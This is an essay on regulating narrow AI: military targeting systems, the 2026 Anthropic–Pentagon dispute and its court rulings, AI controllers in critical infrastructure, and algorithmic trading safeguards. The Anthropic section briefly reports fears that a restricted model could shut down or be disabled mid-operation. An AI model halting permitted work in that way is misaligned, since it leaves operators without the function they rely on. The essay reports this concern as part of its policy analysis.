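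Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, trace modern safety engineering to the nuclear industry, where people set a tolerable level of risk and made engineers prove that a plant met it. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. In the United States, elected representatives and regulators helped set such limits even during the Cold War. Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has set a tolerable level of risk for military AI or made engineers prove that a system meets it. AI companies have instead offered vague goals, such as avoiding large-scale catastrophe, and general tests that don't correspond to any particular military job.

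Safety engineers in other industries grade safety functions by "safety integrity levels". At the lowest level, a safety function fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At the highest, it fails at most 0.01 per cent of the time. The truck classifier described earlier mistook 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones, or about 20 out of 980, which would put it at the lowest level. At the highest level, it would make about one mistake in every ten searches of that size. The comparison is rough, since these levels are meant for things like emergency shut-off systems, but it shows that a respectable accuracy figure can fall far short of what engineers expect when lives depend on a machine.

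Khlaaf and West want armies to apply their own established safety standards, which they think AI companies are weakening. They don't ask armies to follow civilian AI law, so their argument is compatible with separate rules, provided those rules are strict. They also refuse to use human performance as a benchmark, which is harder to accept for weapons. An absolute limit on errors could rule out a drone and leave a commander with only artillery, even if artillery would kill more civilians.

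The only argument that would justify having no rules is that if China's army accepts no limits on AI, any American limit gives China an advantage. Khlaaf and West consider this arms race largely unsubstantiated. Even if it is real, a rule that makes weapons more reliable helps the army that follows it. Requiring a person to approve every strike does slow an army down, so the argument has some force against that rule, but not against rules in general.

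### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A seller can try to limit military uses of AI by contract where the law does not. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

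That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

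The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a say in operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. An under secretary, Emil Michael, later wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because an army under attack can't wait for a company's permission.

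Michael's other evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the litigation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

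Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The war on Iran, in which Maven reportedly used Claude, began the next day.

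Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She added that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

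On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The 2018 law in that case is broader. The majority held that it covers anyone who manipulates a product in a way that could deny its function, even with good intentions, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges took seriously the danger of an "overly constrained" model shutting down and making an operation fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion and deceit rather than at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

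Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

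Neither court had to decide whether the government should use AI for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Anthropic's contract had restricted both uses, but not very effectively. The company had no technical means to enforce the restrictions and couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have learned of a breach. The restrictions also applied only to users of Anthropic's model. If the Washington ruling stands, other suppliers that insist on similar terms will also risk exclusion.

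The Pentagon has a point that a company is an odd choice to set limits on an army, since voters can't remove its executives and another company might choose much worse limits. But that is a reason for elected legislators to set them. Legislated limits matter even more for narrow systems, because a firm that makes only targeting software is unlikely to prohibit its use for targeting people.

### Approval by Congress in advance

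Congress can't foresee every AI system that the government might build. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* therefore proposes that it approve certain systems one at a time:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases" and bans AI in them by default.
2. Agencies may still develop and test systems for those uses.
3. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and test results, who may use it and for what.
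4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law that permits that deployment. The ban stays in place for everything else.

Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A new research office answering only to Congress would examine the proposals. It would have cleared staff and secure computers for classified ones, which would deal with most of the secrecy problem.

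The proposal's main attraction is that an agency would have to wait for Congress to act, whereas today it can usually go ahead if Congress does nothing. The limits would also bind every supplier, and a president couldn't withdraw them alone, as one could the 2024 framework.

One objection is that Congress is slow and divided, so useful systems might wait for years. LawAI considers this a reasonable concern but thinks that automating the government without closer supervision would be worse. For weapons in wartime, Congress would probably have to approve whole types in advance, with limits on targets and an expiry date. It would first have to pass the scheme itself, probably against the wishes of a president who would lose power under it.

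LawAI suggests approving narrow AI in advance as a class. It wants soldiers and civil servants to remain a check on abuses by refusing to take part, and it expects narrow systems to replace too few of them to weaken that check. This is doubtful for weapons, since drones that find their own targets can replace pilots who might have refused to fire on a crowd. Advance approval would therefore have the same weakness as the two-property permission, in the field where the missing human check may matter most. Congress could fix this by excluding weapons and mass surveillance from the advance approval.

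LawAI's candidates for the list are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. LawAI doesn't present these as complete, but none of them would cover a drone attack abroad. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Congress therefore has some months to attach conditions to the command's funding, such as requiring reports to cleared staff on which weapons choose their own targets and how they performed in tests.

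### One drone model and three buyers

Suppose a small European company trains a vision model to find warm bodies in a drone's thermal images. It sells the model to a farm, a border force and an army.

| Buyer | What the model looks for | Duties under the EU AI Act | Other main rules | A possible result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Fawns hidden in the grass before mowing | Few or none | Drone flight rules, privacy law if it films people | The farmer walks across a field for nothing |
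| Border force | People crossing at night | High-risk: risk management, logs, human oversight, registration | Data protection and human-rights law | A patrol stops the wrong person |
| Army | Soldiers to attack | None for the army's use | Law of war, weapons review, the army's own policy | A civilian dies |

The AI Act imposes more duties when a model is sold to a border force than when the same model is sold to a farm, and none when it is sold to an army, where a mistake is most likely to kill. Aguirre's scheme wouldn't correct this, because the model is narrow for all three buyers and passive until someone connects it to a weapon.

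If the company sells all three buyers the same product, it must meet the high-risk standards because of the border force, so the army also gets a better-documented model. But the documents would cover finding people at a border, not whether the model can tell a soldier from a civilian or recognise someone who is surrendering. The company could also avoid the act's requirements for the army's model by making a separate military version. It may not give any of this much thought, as small firms commonly told Boulanin and colleagues that the military potential of civilian products was rarely a top priority.

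A government might also claim the exemption for its border force's drones by calling migrants a threat to national security. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned communications data, and judges would have to decide how far it applies to the AI Act's broader exemption.

A foreign army might also be able to use the company's model without an export licence if the company put it online for anyone to download. The EU controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses, including some software. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that these controls exclude software that is generally available to the public.

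In the United States, the farm would mainly deal with aviation rules. The border force might have to test the model and assess its effects under the budget office's rules, unless the model was part of a national security system. The army would need a senior review under Directive 3000.09 if the drone chose its own human targets. That is more AI-specific scrutiny than a European army faces under the AI Act, but the Pentagon can rewrite or waive the directive by itself.

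A legislator could make the military exemption conditional. The army's version would be exempt from the civilian duties only if security-cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command had checked it against a published limit on errors for its military task. The inspectors would want to test it with farm workers, wounded soldiers and people with their hands up, in the places where the army plans to fly it.

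## Should sector regulators or a general AI law govern AI that runs critical infrastructure?

Sector regulators are best placed to approve AI that controls critical infrastructure, because they know how a grid or a reactor fails and can often keep unsafe equipment out of service. A general AI law is more useful for duties needed in every sector, such as keeping logs, and for sectors where nobody checks control software before use. The Future of Life Institute would leave narrow AI to the law of its field, but under that law a grid controller can go into use without outside approval.

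### The control loop and the safety system

Automatic control is a loop. Sensors measure something, such as the voltage on a power line, and a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction. A motor, valve or switch carries it out, and the sensors measure again. In a water plant, the loop might adjust the dose of a chemical. A power grid has many loops running at different speeds, from relays that disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second to schedules that operators plan a day ahead. In air traffic, people are still part of the loop, since a human controller watches the radar and tells a pilot by radio where to fly.

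Many plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, that stops the process only when a measurement crosses a limit. In 2021, someone at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, changed the target for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed and changed it back. If the operator had missed it, a safety system that measured the water's alkalinity could have stopped the pump, whether the cause was a hacker, a careless employee or a faulty AI controller.

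Suppose an AI controller gives a dangerous command ten times a year, and the safety system fails to stop one in a thousand. A dangerous command would then get through about once a century, provided the two systems fail independently. If both rely on the same broken sensor, they will be wrong at the same time. An attacker may also reprogram the safety system, as happened at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

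A grid is harder to protect with an independent safety system because it has no simple "off" state. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line saves that line but shifts its power onto other lines, which may then overload. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the controllers on the ground, so the two can give conflicting instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while this system was telling them to climb. They hit another aircraft, and 71 people died. An independent safety system therefore also needs a clear rule about which instruction to follow.

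### How much AI controls in 2026

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of AI control. At the lowest level, software gathers information and may suggest a decision, but a person carries it out. At the middle level, the software and the person can both act. At the highest level, the software performs whole tasks by itself, and the person coordinates those tasks and takes over if something breaks.

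Most documented uses in grid control rooms are at the lowest level. GridOptions, a tool used by a European transmission operator, forecasts overloaded lines up to a day ahead and offers several plans to relieve them, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operator picks a plan and carries it out. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey of research on rerouting power by switching lines, still describes GridOptions as the first tool of its kind in real control rooms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, also presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for its staff. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more tools that support operators in real time.

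The clearest signs of AI acting on power systems come from China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu power company. It exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and takes less than 20 milliseconds to work out how to correct voltages. This kind of connection could send commands straight to equipment or show them to an operator first. A newer Chinese project goes further, by its developer's account. According to ESS News' *World’s largest AI-powered 12.8 GWh battery storage cluster comes online in China* (2026), AI agents there forecast, schedule and trade the stored power in a closed loop and learn from the results.

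Some modern industrial controllers also run small AI models at the lowest level of the control system, where few people notice them, to balance loads or keep a machine in a safe state. Water utilities use machine learning to forecast demand, find leaks and adjust pumps, but public descriptions rarely make clear whether a person approves each change. Air traffic management still relies mainly on people, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that human operators bear ultimate responsibility for safety.

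This caution has technical grounds. Researchers often train grid controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points out that a high average score does not rule out a rare catastrophic action, and that controllers trained on one grid often fail on another. It proposes a separate check that blocks unsafe actions while the controller is running. With this check, a controller also worked on a large simulated grid that was not used in its training. The result is encouraging, but the check can block only the dangers its designers thought of.

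### The European route

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI "safety components" used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that the act doesn't ban full automation of these systems. The act does require that people can oversee them, in some cases with built-in limits that the AI can't override.

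The manufacturer also has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, and make the system log its operation. It must declare how accurate the system is and protect it against attack. But for infrastructure, the manufacturer certifies its own compliance and needs no outside approval before selling the system.

It is unclear whether a grid controller is a safety component. The 2024 text defines one as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that could black out a region seems to qualify. But the act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. The manufacturer of a controller that the grid can't run without could therefore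 argue that the controller isn't a safety component, which would mean that an alarm monitoring the controller faces stricter rules than the controller itself.

The EU AI Act's critical infrastructure category doesn't include air traffic. For aviation, cars and trains, the industries with the strongest approval systems, the EU mostly leaves AI to each sector's own safety law. The European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws.

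The infrastructure duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties were postponed partly because companies needed technical standards that weren't ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

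A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendments clarify that this exemption also covers later units of the same model if at least one unit was on the market by the deadline, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Grid equipment often lasts for decades, so a manufacturer might sell an unchanged controller well into the 2030s without meeting the new duties.

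### Sector rules for grids, reactors and aircraft

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and can fine companies that break them. Congress made them mandatory after a 2003 blackout that cut power to about 50 million people. One cause was an alarm system that had failed without the operators noticing.

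Nuclear rules are much stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plant and the people who operate the reactor's controls. A plant needs approval for any equipment change that might create a new kind of accident, so an AI reactor controller would almost certainly need a new licence decision. AI that only helps staff is easier to introduce, and the Diablo Canyon plant in California already uses generative AI to search its documents.

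Aviation regulators also certify equipment before use. Developers normally have to trace each part of their software to a written requirement, which is difficult for a neural network because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody set by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. AI that keeps learning is much harder to certify because it may change after inspectors have tested it.

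Many industries rely on the technical standard IEC 61508 for the safety systems that shut down dangerous machinery. The 2010 edition has no method for approving machine learning and advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more open to AI, and one approach it covers is to let AI control the equipment while a conventional safety function limits what the AI can do. This approach suits a narrow controller well because engineers can list most of the commands it might give.

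The most specific advice on AI in industrial control is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries in all. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They also advise companies to

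- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control;
- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent way into the control network; and
- log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from a person's.

These recommendations are all voluntary. The first also looks impossible to follow where a person would be too slow. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing loads within milliseconds, but would require human approval for decisions such as how to restore service after a failure. Their position conflicts less with the first recommendation than it seems to, because conventional automation already handles most millisecond decisions. A company that wants AI to take over one of these decisions should have to show that the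 AI does better than the existing automation.

### One grid controller under both systems

Suppose a manufacturer builds an AI system that adjusts voltages across a regional grid every five minutes without human approval. The table is based on the assumption that this system counts as a safety component under the AI Act.

| Step | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | US grid reliability standards |
|---|---|---|
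| Approval | The manufacturer certifies its own compliance and registers the system nationally | The grid company decides, unless the controller counts as a "remedial action scheme" |
| Evidence | Risk assessment, test results, data documentation, declared accuracy | For a remedial action scheme, studies of how the grid copes if it fails or acts by mistake |
| Switching it off | Trained staff at the grid company; authorities can order its withdrawal | Certified operators at the grid company; the regional coordinator can order changes to the grid |
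| Updates | New assessment after a substantial change, unless the first one already covered it | New review if a remedial action scheme changes its function |
| Investigation | The manufacturer investigates and reports to a national authority | The grid company investigates; NERC and FERC can open their own inquiry |

A remedial action scheme is equipment that automatically takes corrective action when something goes wrong on the grid. *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022) contrasts these schemes with the usual practice of having operators choose the corrective action by hand. Before a new scheme goes into service, a regional reliability coordinator has up to four months to review it, and the company must resolve any problems the coordinator finds.

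The voltage controller would probably fall outside this review, because NERC's definition excludes many devices that only regulate voltage. The exclusion is understandable for simple equipment, but a chain of excessive voltages blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

If the manufacturer added a second function, such as disconnecting factories after a line fails, the review would be more likely to apply. But NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects *predetermined* conditions. A neural network that learns when to act doesn't fit that definition well, so the grid company could argue that no review is necessary, or the coordinator could insist on a list of conditions that nobody can write.

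The two systems also require different evidence. The European file would describe the controller's training data and accuracy, although the act sets no minimum accuracy. The American review would show what happens to the grid when the controller is wrong, but nobody would have to examine the training data. An inspector needs both kinds of evidence. A controller that errs once in 10,000 decisions makes about ten errors a year at this pace, which is tolerable if each error wastes a little power but unacceptable if one could start a blackout.

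If a blackout caused serious and irreversible disruption, the AI Act would require the European manufacturer to report it within two days and investigate its own product. The manufacturer would have to tell the authorities before altering the controller in a way that might affect the inquiry. This is weaker than an independent investigation, but European grid law also provides for expert panels to investigate major blackouts, and one did so after the failure in Spain and Portugal.

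### Expertise, gaps and speed

There is a strong reason to let sector regulators lead: grid engineers can tell whether a mistaken command would damage a transformer or merely waste some power, while an AI inspector who has never worked on a grid probably can't. Sector regulators can also act when a specific danger appears. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert about data centres that suddenly cut their power use, and told companies to take seven actions, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). These cuts can happen within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

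Sector bodies know less about AI. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards weren't written with self-learning systems in mind, though HSI sells compliance products and has an interest in the problem. CISA and its partners find that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, so a sector regulator can't simply borrow them. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Investigators would struggle to explain a blackout without records of this, so the AI Act's logging duty would help here.

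Some sectors have no regulator like NERC. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. It withdrew the instruction months later, after states and water associations sued. American water plants must meet strict limits on what is in the water, but nobody has to approve the software that controls chemical dosing. The best argument for a general law is that, under sector law alone, an AI controller in a small town's water system will face few checks.

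Failures also cross from one sector to another. When a line fault disturbed the grid in northern Virginia in July 2024, about 60 data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment, suddenly cutting demand by some 1,500 megawatts and leaving grid operators to manage the surplus. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and digital networks as hubs through which a local failure can spread. A regulator that inspects only power companies might approve each of them and still miss this risk. Sector bodies can close such gaps, but usually after the first incident. In September 2026, PJM (2026), which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, presented NERC definitions of data-centre owners and operators that could help bring them under grid rules.

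A general AI law doesn't automatically stop AI systems from interacting badly. The AI Act's duties apply to one system at a time, but several systems can cause a problem together even if none is faulty. For example, two voltage controllers in neighbouring regions could each pass every test and then counteract each other's adjustments. Finding this problem requires simulating the controllers together, which takes a grid model and the authority to demand data from both companies.

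Sector standards can be even slower than general AI laws, even though the European delay supports critics who call those laws slow. In 2016 a wildfire in California disturbed the grid, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power disconnected because of how the equipment's software responded. FERC ordered a broad new set of standards for such equipment in 2023. In July 2026, PJM (2026) still listed drafts for comment and a vote in August. The companies that must obey NERC's standards also vote on them, which brings in practical knowledge but gives companies a chance to weaken or delay costly rules. The sector's advantage in speed comes from urgent alerts, which NERC can issue without waiting for a standard.

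### Three ways to combine them

A legislator could write common duties into a general law and let sector regulators enforce them. The grid regulator would decide how accurate AI must be for voltage control, and the general law would require every controller to keep usable logs. The EU's approach to aviation is similar. This arrangement makes most sense if investigations keep finding the same weaknesses in different sectors, such as missing records or models that become less accurate as conditions change.

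Another option is to leave legal authority with the sector regulators and set up a central team of AI specialists to help them. The team could test a neural network for the grid regulator one month and for the nuclear regulator the next. This arrangement would suit a country whose regulators already have strong approval powers but can't each hire enough specialists. It would do little for American water plants, because there is no approval process for the team to assist.

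The third model uses the general law as a default. A narrow controller would face its full requirements unless a sector body had reviewed that type of system, including its AI, before use. A reactor controller would answer to the nuclear regulator, while the water controller and probably the voltage controller would need an outside assessment under the general law. This model fits the two-property permission best, because lighter treatment would depend on someone having checked the system. The main cost would fall on small utilities, which could share assessments if they bought the same product.

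The third model also depends on sector reviews being good enough to replace the general one, which regulators could test first. They could plant faults in a simulated grid controller, some in its training data and others in how it responds to a failing power line. Grid inspectors, AI specialists and a mixed team would then examine it separately. If the grid inspectors missed most of the training-data faults, their approval alone shouldn't exempt a controller from the general law.

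## What do algorithmic trading rules show about supervising fast, narrow systems?

Trading programs are narrow systems that act too fast for anyone to approve each decision, and the law permits them subject to extra duties. Aguirre cites them as an example of strong autonomy. Experience with them suggests that automatic limits can contain a runaway system, but that firms are poor judges of whether their own limits work. Trading is unusually easy to supervise because every order passes through an exchange or similar venue that can stop it, the losses are mostly financial, and exchanges can cancel some bad trades.

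### Controls from the program to the exchange

When a program decides to buy shares, it sends an order through a broker to an exchange, which matches it with someone else's order to sell. In the United States, the broker has to check the order before it leaves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for this purpose in November 2010. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject an order if

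- it would take the broker or a customer over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is outside set bounds; or
- it looks like a duplicate.

The broker must keep these financial limits under its own exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them to trade faster. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

European law covers more of a program's life. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, sets the general duties, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, fills in the details:

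- Before using a program, the firm tests it away from the live market, limits how much it may trade, and has a designated person authorise it.
- Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other automatic limits cap the value and size of orders and the number of messages, and a "throttle" disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated employee turns it back on.
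- While the program trades, both the trader and an independent risk team monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- In an emergency, a kill function immediately cancels every order that hasn't yet traded.
- Once a year, the firm assesses itself and tests its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

RTS 6 doesn't require anyone outside the firm to approve the program. The kill function also can't reverse completed trades.

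The exchange provides the last set of controls. US price bands stop trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry association, gives widths of 5, 10 or 20 per cent for most stocks, and wider bands for very low-priced ones. With a 5 per cent band and an average price of $100, trades can happen only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The whole stock market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, though neither pause applies late in the session. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. These halts apply to both people and programs, so nobody has to identify the program that caused the fall before trading stops.

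### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash shows that a market can fail even when its programs work as their designers intended. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program a target of selling 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

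If trading volume doubled, the program would sell twice as fast. But volume can rise because fast traders are passing the same contracts among themselves, so the program could speed up when few buyers wanted to keep the contracts it was selling.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, the standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover, but many individual stocks were still falling. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments earlier, and exchanges later cancelled such trades.

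Kirilenko and colleagues examined trading by every account in the contract. High-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. They and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb the sale. Limits on each firm's losses might not have helped, because the danger came from how the firms' programs interacted. The causes are still disputed, and American prosecutors later also blamed fake orders from Navinder Sarao, a trader in London.

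### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of US stock trading, lost over $460 million in one morning, about a year after Rule 15c3-5 began to apply. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to July 2012, when a technician installed new order-routing software on only seven of eight servers and nobody checked the eighth.

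That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, without retesting Power Peg afterward. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

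Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Its staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

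Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, without considering whether the order router might malfunction. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The firm also had a warning the previous October, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) case, the first under the rule.

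### How a limit caps the loss

The account that collected Knight's unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight lost $460 million on them, about 7 per cent of their value.

The loss is roughly *g* × *t* × *p*, where *g* is the position's growth per second, *t* is the number of seconds before orders stop, and *p* is the share of the position's value that the firm loses in closing it. An automatic limit keeps *g* × *t* from exceeding a chosen amount, however fast the program runs. The table applies Knight's figures to several ways of stopping the program.

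| What stops the program | Time | Position | Loss at 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block at $2 million | 1 second | $2 million | $140,000 |
| Automatic block at $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| Alert after 5 seconds, then a person who needs a minute | 65 seconds | $160 million | $11 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The calculation is rough because the positions didn't grow at a steady rate. Smaller positions would probably have lost a smaller share of their value too, since Knight's own trades were moving prices. A block may come slightly late if the limit counts only completed trades while more orders are on their way. RTS 6 deals with this by requiring firms to count every order against the limit as soon as they send it.

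The $2 million limit might have been too tight for a large broker on a normal day, and a firm that keeps blocking its own legitimate orders will be tempted to raise the limit. But even the $100 million block would have prevented more than 98 per cent of the loss.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating an order to sell $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, describes what followed.

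Blocks that the trader couldn't override stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader also saw a pop-up with 711 warnings and overrode those that could be overridden. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The rest of the order went to a program designed to spread the sale over the day. Other controls then blocked or suspended about $170 billion more. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

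The monitoring staff didn't help. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts. A separate risk team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts the team should have seen, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) identifies a hard block on the total value of an order as the most important control missing at Citigroup's London firm, though its New York desk had one. The London firm had also tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The Authority, the British regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, had repeatedly warned it about weak trading controls. The Authority and a second regulator fined the firm £61.6 million in total.

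Citigroup's controls worked much better than Knight's, since over 99 per cent of the mistaken order never traded. But the case is poor evidence that confirmation screens work, because the trader, a trained professional, clicked through several chances to stop.

### Do the controls reduce harm?

There is better evidence about the effects of trading programs than about the controls on them. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that the programs have made trading easier by many measures in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of stress. The CFTC (2020) reported that its staff had found no correlation between growth in automated trading and increased volatility in futures markets.

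Neither finding shows what would happen without the controls. Firms rarely publish the orders they block, so researchers mostly see the failures. Still, the argument for limits before submission depends little on statistics, because a working limit stops the orders that exceed it. This happened on a huge scale in the Citigroup case.

The evidence on trading halts is more mixed. Prices recovered just after the five-second pause in 2010, though they might have recovered anyway. In March 2020, US stocks fell far enough to trigger the 7 per cent halt on four days, and the fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of them.

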